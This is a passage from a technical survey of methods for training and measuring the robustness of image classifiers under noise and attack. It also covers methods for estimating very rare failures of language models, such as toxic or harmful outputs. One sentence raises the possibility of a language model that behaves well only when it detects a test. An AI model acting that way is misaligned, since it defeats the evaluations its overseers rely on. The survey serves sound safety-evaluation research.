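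$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\max(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

CVaR is never lower than the quantile, and no other convex measure bounds the quantile more tightly. The table compares the measures for three failure probabilities, again with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. The first and last columns show the pinhole and strip classifiers under uniform noise.

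| Measure | $p$ = 0.000001 | $p$ = 0.005 | $p$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Norm with $q=10$ | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Quantile with $\rho=0.01$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR with $\rho=0.01$ | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Training on the worst share of the noise

The CVaR formula leads to a simple training method:

1. Draw a set of random changes to each training image and compute the loss on every altered copy.
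2. Adjust $\alpha$ in small steps until about a share $\rho$ of the losses lie above it.
3. Change the network's parameters to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed $\alpha$.
4. Repeat with new images and new changes.

Finding $\alpha$ is a convex problem for any network, so small steps cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The search for the most damaging change in adversarial training has no such guarantee.

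Robey and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect little loss of ordinary accuracy. They compared the best linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes under two robustness requirements. If the classifier must resist every change in a Euclidean ball, the gap between its ordinary error rate and the lowest possible one does not shrink as the dimension $d$ grows. If it may fail on any fixed share of changes, however small, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

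The cause is the same geometry that makes random changes so much weaker than chosen ones. In 3,072 dimensions, a model needs about the same margin to keep its label on 99% of the changes in a ball as to keep it on every change in a ball 4% as wide.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with uniform noise and projected gradient descent (PGD), both limited to changes of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm. The last column gives the percentage of images for which the network misclassified at most 1% of noisy copies.

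| Training | Right on clean images (%) | Right under noise (%) | Right under PGD attack (%) | At most 1% of copies wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| Norm of Rice and colleagues | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 74.76 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

CVaR training lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point and produced the network that performed best under noise. The attack succeeded against that network on more than 99% of images, and by this measure alone it ranked below the standard network.

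### When a wrong answer costs nothing

*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under the original quantile goal, a classifier can get an image wrong and still receive a perfect score on it if it is right on nearly all altered copies. The paper's example is a classifier with a thin spike of the wrong label reaching exactly to the image. The spike has too little volume to affect the quantile. Minimising the quantile is therefore not guaranteed to produce a compromise between ordinary and adversarial training, although that was one of the main reasons for proposing this goal.

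Bungert and colleagues suggested counting an image as a failure if the classifier is wrong on the unaltered image or on more than a share $\rho$ of its altered versions.

Real networks show a milder form of the problem. In one of Robey and colleagues' tests on photographs of house numbers, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 80.69% of the clean images but 85.55% of noisy copies, so it must have misclassified some clean images while correctly classifying many noisy versions of them.

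### One benchmark for 229 networks

The few earlier studies of training for probabilistic robustness used different measures and compared their methods with only a handful of adversarial training methods. In *PRBench* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on 13 training methods. They trained 229 networks with ten architectures on seven image datasets.

The table shows their results for five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Training used changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The noise scores are for uniform noise of up to 0.03 and up to 0.12. The larger amount can move a pixel value by about 31 out of 255. The AT-PR method in the last row is explained below.

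| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Noise score at 0.03 (%) | Noise score at 0.12 (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |

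Adversarial training does better than noise training and CVaR at both noise levels, the reverse of what Robey and colleagues had found. All six adversarial training methods in the benchmark scored above 99% at 0.03 and above 93% at 0.12 on this network. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training also produces probabilistic robustness with no extra work. They offered the "bold hypothesis" that developers may have little practical need for separate methods for it, though they did not consider such methods obsolete.

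The CVaR row also shows why the choice of attack matters. This network classified 41.79% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, 33.45% under a twenty-step one, and none under AutoAttack. The PGD attacks were too weak to find many of the network's errors, so the first two figures overstate its robustness.

### The images left out of the score

The noise scores and attack scores in this table have different denominators. Accuracy under attack counts every test image, so an image that the network gets wrong even before the attack is a failure. The noise score counts only images that the network classified correctly before any noise. It therefore leaves out 16% of the images for the PGD-trained network, but only 5% for the standard network. The omitted images are probably the harder ones, which would further raise the PGD-trained network's noise score relative to the standard network's.

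Zhang and colleagues chose this denominator because, they argued, an image that stays wrong under noise is not robust in any useful sense. They thought Robey and colleagues' inclusion of such images was probably an inconsistency. But Robey and colleagues compared each answer with the true label, so an image that stays wrong already counted against the network. Zhang and colleagues also cite a rule that the robustness of a misclassified image "should be 0", but a score of zero lowers the average and excluding the image does not.

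Their own figures for the gap between training and test images must use a different denominator. For the PGD-trained network at 0.03, they report a test score of 99.63% and a gap of 11.4 percentage points, which would put the training score at 111%.

Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy gives the percentage of cases in which a network is right on both the clean image and its noisy copy. The table below lists these percentages, calculated from the published scores. It also includes a network trained on Gaussian noise and one trained with KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training.

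| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| CVaR | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |

Much of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues comes from which images are counted in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues report that at most 1% of noisy copies cause an error on 98.01% of the images they count for PGD training and 92.56% for CVaR. If all images are counted, these shares become 82.2% and 83.2%, and the PGD figure almost matches Robey and colleagues' 82.3%.

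The remaining disagreement is about CVaR itself. Zhang and colleagues' CVaR network had a clean accuracy of 89.91%, about four points lower than the original. Plain noise training beat it on every noise measure and took a twentieth of the time. Noise training had achieved nothing in Robey and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear whether concentrating on the worst share of the noise helps at all.

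Both groups tested each image with 100 noisy copies, which is a small sample for checking a 1% limit. An image with a true failure probability of 2% has about a 40% chance of producing at most one error and so passing the test.

### What adversarial training costs under noise

At the noise level used in training, the PGD-trained network is right on both versions of the image in 83.5% of cases, nine percentage points less than a standard network with no robustness training. At a noise level of 0.12, the PGD-trained network is right more often, in 79.5% of cases against 44.6% for the standard network. A developer who expects only faint noise and no attacker would do better with the standard network.

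The advantage at high noise is real, as one would expect if attacks and noise cross the same nearly flat boundary. The noise-trained networks were trained on changes of only up to 0.03, and the uniform-noise version got worse quickly beyond that. The published comparison includes no network trained on noise of up to 0.12, the obvious choice for someone who expects such noise.

The ranking also depends on the type of noise used in the test. With uniform noise, Gaussian-noise training scores higher than PGD training at noise sizes up to 0.10 and the same at 0.12. With Gaussian noise, PGD training is ahead at 0.12, by 76.7% to 65.8%. Every network in this comparison scored lower under Gaussian noise than under uniform noise of the same nominal size, which suggests that the Gaussian draws contained larger changes.

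The drawback of adversarial training also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five vision transformers, a newer type of image network, already trained on other images. For the largest, the same calculation at 0.12 gives 86.7% for standard training, 85.6% for PGD training and 89.1% for uniform-noise training. Noise training also beats PGD training at 0.12 on three of the other four. AutoAttack still defeats the standard and noise-trained versions on essentially every image.

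"Free" is therefore accurate for a developer who needs protection from attackers anyway and has accepted the loss of clean accuracy, but misleading for one concerned only with random noise, because the same training can make the network wrong more often.

### What a noise test adds after an attack

The standard, noise-trained and CVaR networks all score zero under AutoAttack. But at noise of up to 0.12, they are right on both versions of the image in 44.6%, 66.4% and 61.4% of cases, respectively.

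The PGD-trained network classifies 83.8% of clean images correctly and withstands AutoAttack on 46.3%, so the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one on 37.5% of images. Noise of the same maximum size causes errors on about 0.3% of all noisy copies. If these errors all occur on images that the attack defeats, the average failure probability under noise for those images is about 0.8%.

A noise test adds less information when comparing adversarially trained networks. Adversarial logit pairing, the defence Hendrycks and Dietterich had also examined, withstood AutoAttack on 48.4% of images, compared with 44.8% for KL-PGD. But with noise of up to 0.12, it classified both the clean and noisy versions correctly for only 69.0% of images, compared with 82.9% for KL-PGD. Most of that gap reflected clean accuracy, which was 74.0% for adversarial logit pairing and 87.6% for KL-PGD. On images they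 classified correctly without noise, their noise scores differed by only 1.5 points.

Every network in the first PRBench table keeps at least 97% of its correct answers under noise of size 0.03, so a network's clean accuracy predicts its accuracy under faint noise fairly well. A noise test is more informative when the noise is larger than the changes used in training, especially for networks that attacks defeat completely.

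### Training against the widest failure region

Adversarial training looks for the input with the highest loss, which may lie in a narrow region that noise rarely hits. The method AT-PR, from 2025, looks for a wide region instead. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to find several adversarial examples for the same image. The benchmark used five.
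2. From each one, follow the gradient to the nearest decision boundary and measure the distance.
3. Train on the adversarial example that is furthest from its boundary.

The selected example lies at the centre of the largest ball of failing inputs that the search found. Removing that ball should reduce the failure probability more than removing a narrow region. But in high dimensions, even a wide region can have a tiny probability. The method also finds only regions that PGD can reach.

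In PRBench, AT-PR did better than PGD training on clean images and under noise, and slightly worse under AutoAttack. Each pass through the data took more than five times as long with AT-PR. KL-PGD achieved a similar balance with much less training time.

Zhang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD only as a diagnostic, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the training loss. Its attack ignores the correct label and looks for the change to the image that most alters the network's output probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, KL-PGD beat AT-PR on clean accuracy, under AutoAttack and in every column of the table of products, and each pass took 27 seconds, compared with 160 for AT-PR. AT-PR keeps a small lead at 0.12 only if the score leaves out misclassified images.

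### A lower bound on probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, starts from a bound on the quantity it tries to improve. Let $\omega$ be the distribution of noisy copies around an image, and let $v$ be a second distribution that favours inputs with a high loss, with density $v(x) = e^{cL(x)}/Z$. Here $c$ is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the total probability equal to 1. If $g$ is the lowest value of $cL$ at any input where the network fails, and $g$ is positive, then

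$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\ln Z - H(\omega) - \mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\Vert\,v)}{g}.$$

The entropy of the noise, $H(\omega)$, measures its spread and is not changed by training. The goal is to push the two distributions apart so that nearby inputs rarely have a high loss.

The bound is simpler than it looks. The numerator equals $c$ times the average loss under noise, as the paper's appendix confirms, and $g$ is $c$ times the lowest loss at any failure, $L_{\min}$. The constant cancels, which leaves

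$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[L]}{L_{\min}}.$$

This is Markov's inequality, the elementary rule that a quantity which is never negative cannot often be far above its average.

The assumption that $g$ is positive always holds for the paper's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At a failure, some wrong label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

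The bound can be very loose. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every noisy copy. It never fails, but its average loss is 0.105, so with $L_{\min} = \ln 2$ the bound guarantees only 85% robustness. Guaranteeing 99% would take an average loss below 0.007.

### From the bound to the training method

The most direct way to raise this bound is to lower the average loss under noise, which is what noise training does. The published method takes a different route:

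1. Start from a random image and move it in 100 small steps towards the training image and towards a higher loss, adding a little noise each time.
2. Give the resulting example a weight of $e^{-\beta L}$, so that those with the highest losses count for less.
3. Update the network using the weighted losses.

With many examples per image and $\beta$ equal to $c$, the weights would exactly cancel the first step's preference for high losses, and the method would be a form of noise training that needs more computation. In practice, the method uses one example per image, and the experiments set $c$ to 0.42 and $\beta$ to 0.001. At these settings, raising an example's loss by 10 lowers its weight by only 1%, so the method is very close to ordinary adversarial training on examples from a different attack.

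The appendix analyses this version too. With $\lambda = c-\beta = 0.419$, and after some reweighting of the training images, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[e^{\lambda L}\big].$$

This is another measure between the average and the largest loss. The bound on probabilistic robustness still holds when this measure replaces the average loss, but the bound is looser. Robey and colleagues had tested a method based on the same kind of measure and found that it did worse under noise than standard training.

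The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD attack (%) | Noise score at 0.1 (%) | Noise score at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |
| The same without weights | 82.96 | 32.15 | 94.86 | 79.81 |

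The full method had the highest noise scores of the nine training methods in the main comparison, for both networks and both image collections. Its gain over PGD training is small at 0.1 and larger at 0.2, and it comes with a loss of 13 points under attack. On clean images, AT-PR does worse here than PGD training, although it did better in PRBench.

These noise scores are far above clean accuracy, so they evidently also exclude misclassified images. If they use the same denominator as PRBench, the new method classifies both the clean and noisy versions of an image correctly 66.5% of the time at 0.2, compared with 63.2% for PGD training.

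The weights, which the paper describes as essential, raised the noise score at 0.2 by less than a point on this network and by about three points on a larger network trained on CIFAR-100. A three-point effect is surprising for nearly equal weights, and the published tables give a single figure for each network, without showing how much results vary between training runs. The comparison also omits CVaR networks and networks trained on random noise, although noise training is the most direct way to raise the paper's own bound.

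## Estimating very rare failures of language models, 2024 to 2026

An image classifier always returns the same label for the same image, its test images come with correct labels, and a tester can alter an image by a tiny amount. Language models differ on all three points, so researchers had to adapt the methods for estimating failure probabilities.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To add a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

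The norm ball and the small random steps of multilevel splitting don't carry over directly to text, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The answer to a fixed prompt also varies from run to run, unless the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest score. Many failures, such as harmful advice, can't be found by checking against a reference answer, so a person or another model has to judge each answer.

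### Random prompts and random answers

Let $D$ be a distribution of prompts and $M(\cdot \mid x)$ the model's distribution of answers to a prompt $x$. The overall failure probability averages over both:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}[\,y \text{ is a failure}\,]\Big].$$

Models with the same failure probability $p$ can fail in very different ways. Suppose a consistent model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while an erratic model fails once in 10,000 attempts on any prompt. Both have $p = 0.0001$. Asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the erratic model's failure rate to at most about 3 in 100 million but doesn't change the consistent model's. A tester who collects a million answers to a single prompt can measure the erratic model's failure rate well, but will almost certainly see no failures from the consistent model.

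Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate random prompts from random answers to a fixed prompt because they require different searches. The tester looks for inputs that cause a failure when the prompts are random, and looks through the possible answers when the prompt is fixed. Even GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers.

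### The chance that a random prompt yields a given token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the randomness of the answer by setting the temperature to zero. They asked how likely a prompt drawn from $D$ is to make a chosen token $t$ come next:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t].$$

They studied events too rare to appear in training because a model in use may handle far more inputs than in training, and different ones, including inputs chosen by an attacker. They also hoped such estimates might one day expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

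They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words drawn one by one. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs, so few that plain random sampling would almost always return zero.

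Two of their methods use importance sampling, the reweighting technique that Uesato and colleagues had applied to driving and walking agents. Both make a prompt more likely if it raises the score of the target token:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token there raises the target's score on average, and draws the helpful tokens more often.
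- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time. It can therefore pick up combinations, as when the target appears only if the last two tokens of the prompt match.

Both methods have to find prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton's other methods work with activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the last activations before the token scores, 512 numbers per prompt, for $n$ random prompts. It splits each record into a part along the direction that leads most directly to the target token, and a remainder. It treats the parts and remainders as independent, so it pairs every part with every remainder and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target. From 65,536 records this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, which can be counted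 quickly by sorting. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simpler baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The gradient method beat the random walk on the smaller models but did worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

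Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in activations, because finding a failing prompt can be much harder than estimating how common such prompts are. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function's outputs as random.

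The set-up is very different from real use. The tokens in each prompt are independent, so the "English" prompts are strings of unrelated words, and a developer worried about one token could block it. Yang and colleagues point out that the reference values are also rough for the rarest targets. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its estimate has a standard error of nearly 50%.

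### Splitting among activations

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), returned to the same models and tokens with multilevel splitting. Activations vary continuously, so small random steps make sense there:

1. Record the activations for random prompts and rescale them so that the numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
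2. Fit a probability distribution to them. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution for each number, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve.
3. Draw samples from the fitted distribution, and score each by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token.
4. Run the splitting algorithm on these samples, with the gradient of the fitted distribution guiding each step towards typical activations.

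The result is accurate only if the fitted distribution resembles the real one far out in its tails, where there are no recorded activations to check it. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly for hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails. A positive estimate also proves less than it did for image classifiers, because the failing activations may not correspond to any prompt.

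They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 under this loss, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite cost, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with

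$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high.

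The best method depended on $\alpha$. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the decomposition did best, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for those tokens, which probably explains why they did worse here than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, where the fitted curve had replaced the zeros.

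Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high. But the decomposition overestimates because it falsely assumes independence, and nobody chose the size of the excess. Multiplying a less biased estimate by a stated safety factor would also be cautious, and readers would know the size of the margin.

### Importance sampling on arithmetic questions

A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million answers, and one that is right 99.999% of the time makes 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) understates this hundredfold difference as an order of magnitude. Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss the difference, because the less reliable model would answer 1,000 questions without a mistake 37% of the time.

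Kim and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. One is about what percentage of a fish's length its attached remoras (smaller fish) make up. The model answers each version $K$ times, and a version counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong.

The mistakes clustered on particular inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI run at low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures on a template about coloured juggling balls came from versions with the fraction 2/7. Another model repeatedly converted cups of water into teaspoons, without being asked, when a recipe called for one cup.

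Importance sampling exploits this pattern. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of version $z$ under the original distribution, here uniform, and $Q(z)$ its probability under the distribution that the tester draws from. With $f(z_i) = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i)\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}, \qquad z_i\sim Q.$$

Suppose the fraction blank can take ten equally likely values, and the tester draws 2/7 half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Each failure with 2/7 then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 failures, and each failure with another value counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 failures. If 2/7 causes 82% of all failures, the tester needs about half as many questions as with plain sampling.

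If the other 18% are spread evenly over the remaining versions, concentrating on 2/7 can save at most a factor of 5.6, however rare that value is. The savings measured for gpt-oss-20b on this template ranged from a factor of 2.4 to 5.4.

Nobody knows in advance which values cause trouble, so Kim and colleagues learned $Q$ with the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with every value in every blank equally likely.
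2. Draw a set of questions from the current $Q$ and keep those that the model gets wrong.
3. For each blank, work out what share of these failures has each value, weighting each failure by $P/Q$.
4. Move $Q$ a tenth of the way towards those shares, and return to step 2 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Mix the result with some of the original distribution. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, no failure can count for more than 10.

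The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43. Most of the other savings were between 1-fold and 17-fold. The 156-fold saving appeared only with 16 votes per question, and with four votes on the same template the saving was 1.06-fold. Voting removes most mistakes caused by randomness in the answers but leaves those caused by the question. Only mistakes caused by the question have a pattern in the blanks that $Q$ can learn.

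On the remora template with 16 votes, the estimated failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All three models are right more than 99.9% of the time, but the worst fails 2.4 times as often as the best. These rates are for versions of a single problem sampled uniformly, which doesn't match the mix of inputs any user would give a model in practice.

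The method also needs failures to learn from, so a round without any leaves $Q$ unchanged. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, even the largest rounds, with 100,000 questions, would at first contain about one failure each. Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial interval instead, with an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million. The "five-nines" figure in their title therefore comes from plain sampling. Each template also has only 100,000 versions, so a tester could run them all. The researchers did so, and simulated new tests by drawing from the stored answers. The method would be more useful for question sets too large to run in full.

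### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

With a fixed prompt, the tester can apply the same formula to whole answers. The weight of an answer is then a product over its tokens,

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\prod_{\tau}\frac{p(y_\tau\mid y_{<\tau})}{q(y_\tau\mid y_{<\tau})},$$

where $p$ is the model under test, $q$ is the altered model that the tester samples from, and $y_{<\tau}$ is the answer so far. Small differences multiply. If $p$ gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability 10% higher than $q$ does, the answer has a weight of nearly 14,000, and a single such answer can dominate the estimate.

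The altered model can also miss whole kinds of failure, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high, as happens when a failure predictor misses a danger.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes one that is very hard to read. The technique repeatedly cuts the current story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. It does not require building an altered model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$.

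Yang and colleagues retrained the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original at each token. The penalty grew when a few answers started to dominate the weights used in the estimate. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as $10^{-9}$. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing in the answer and have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling would, including the retraining. The estimates were still rough: with 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across the events rarer than $10^{-7}$.

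### Copying promising drafts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and redistribute the effort while it writes. Their method, from October 2026, resembles splitting but keeps some unpromising drafts too:

1. Start $N$ answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the model extend every draft by a few tokens.
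3. Sort the drafts into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by copying drafts from that group at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Return to step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 96 of 100 drafts look harmless and 4 look suspicious. After step 4 there are 50 of each, with a weight of 0.0192 per harmless draft and 0.0008 per suspicious one. The model then continues many more suspicious drafts, and each failure among them counts for less. Because every group keeps its total weight, the estimate is right on average however the drafts are grouped.

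The grouping affects how much the estimate varies. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on a model that writes short stories, counting a story as a failure if a separate classifier scored it as toxic. Plain sampling of about a million stories gave a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. The best version grouped early drafts by the similarity of their activations and later ones by the classifier's score, and it needed about half as many stories as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the classifier's score throughout needed 2.6 times as many stories as plain sampling, because the first words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Random groups needed more than five times as many.

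The best version's average over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference, partly by luck. The reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of 28%, and the estimates from individual runs varied by more than the probability being estimated.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In three categories, their average estimates differed from direct counts by 14% to 26%. But the failure rates in those categories were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Plain sampling with the same number of answers, 1,024, would have found about 27 and 39 failures in the first two, so these tests provide little evidence about very rare events.

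A clearer advantage appears when the definition of failure changes after the test. The stories all come from the original model, so a tester can score the same set again. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures, the estimates from the versions that used activations were within 3% of the direct count at the lowest threshold. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the newly included stories.

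### Making a failure common and extrapolating back

Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can make failures too rare to measure by counting them in a sample. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords safely in code. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can reveal part of the secret. A sample of two thousand answers typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. The zero-failure bound then puts both rates below 0.15%, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped.

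Their method, also from October 2026, runs the fine-tuning in reverse. Let $p_M$ be the model before fine-tuning and $p_N$ the model after it. For each possible next token $u$, define

$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)\big]-\log Z_\alpha,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha=0$ the earlier one. Higher values push the model further away from what it learned in fine-tuning, which should bring the failure back.

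1. Amplify: build these models for a range of $\alpha$.
2. Locate: choose a value $\alpha^*$ where failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line. To save judging answers at this stage, the method infers the shape of the line from how far each model's answers have moved from those of $p_M$.
3. Estimate: draw 1,024 answers at $\alpha^*$, count the failures, and follow the line back to $\alpha = 0$ or $-1$.

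The slope of the line comes from the same 1,024 answers. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers, and the token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure becomes more likely as $\alpha$ rises. Averaging this growth over the sampled failures gives the slope of the log failure rate.

In the password example, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed at $\alpha^*=4.5$, a rate of 12%. If each unit of $\alpha$ multiplied the rate by five, the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.4, so the estimate can have a large error if the line bends.

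Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Twenty-nine of the comparisons involved short expressions like the password check, where failures tend to look alike. The other 12 involved longer functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows six of them, each labelled with its number in a public catalogue of software weaknesses and the model's training step. It compares the extrapolation with an importance sampling estimate from the same 1,024 answers. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified ones.

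| Task and training step | Direct failure rate (failures counted) | Extrapolation ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-329, step 10 | 0.00012 (21) | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| CWE-502, step 8 | 0.00010 (5) | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| CWE-502, step 9 | 0.00008 (8) | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| CWE-347, step 6 | 0.0011 (23) | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| CWE-329, step 7 | 0.0039 (20) | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
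| CWE-400, step 8 | 0.029 (148) | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

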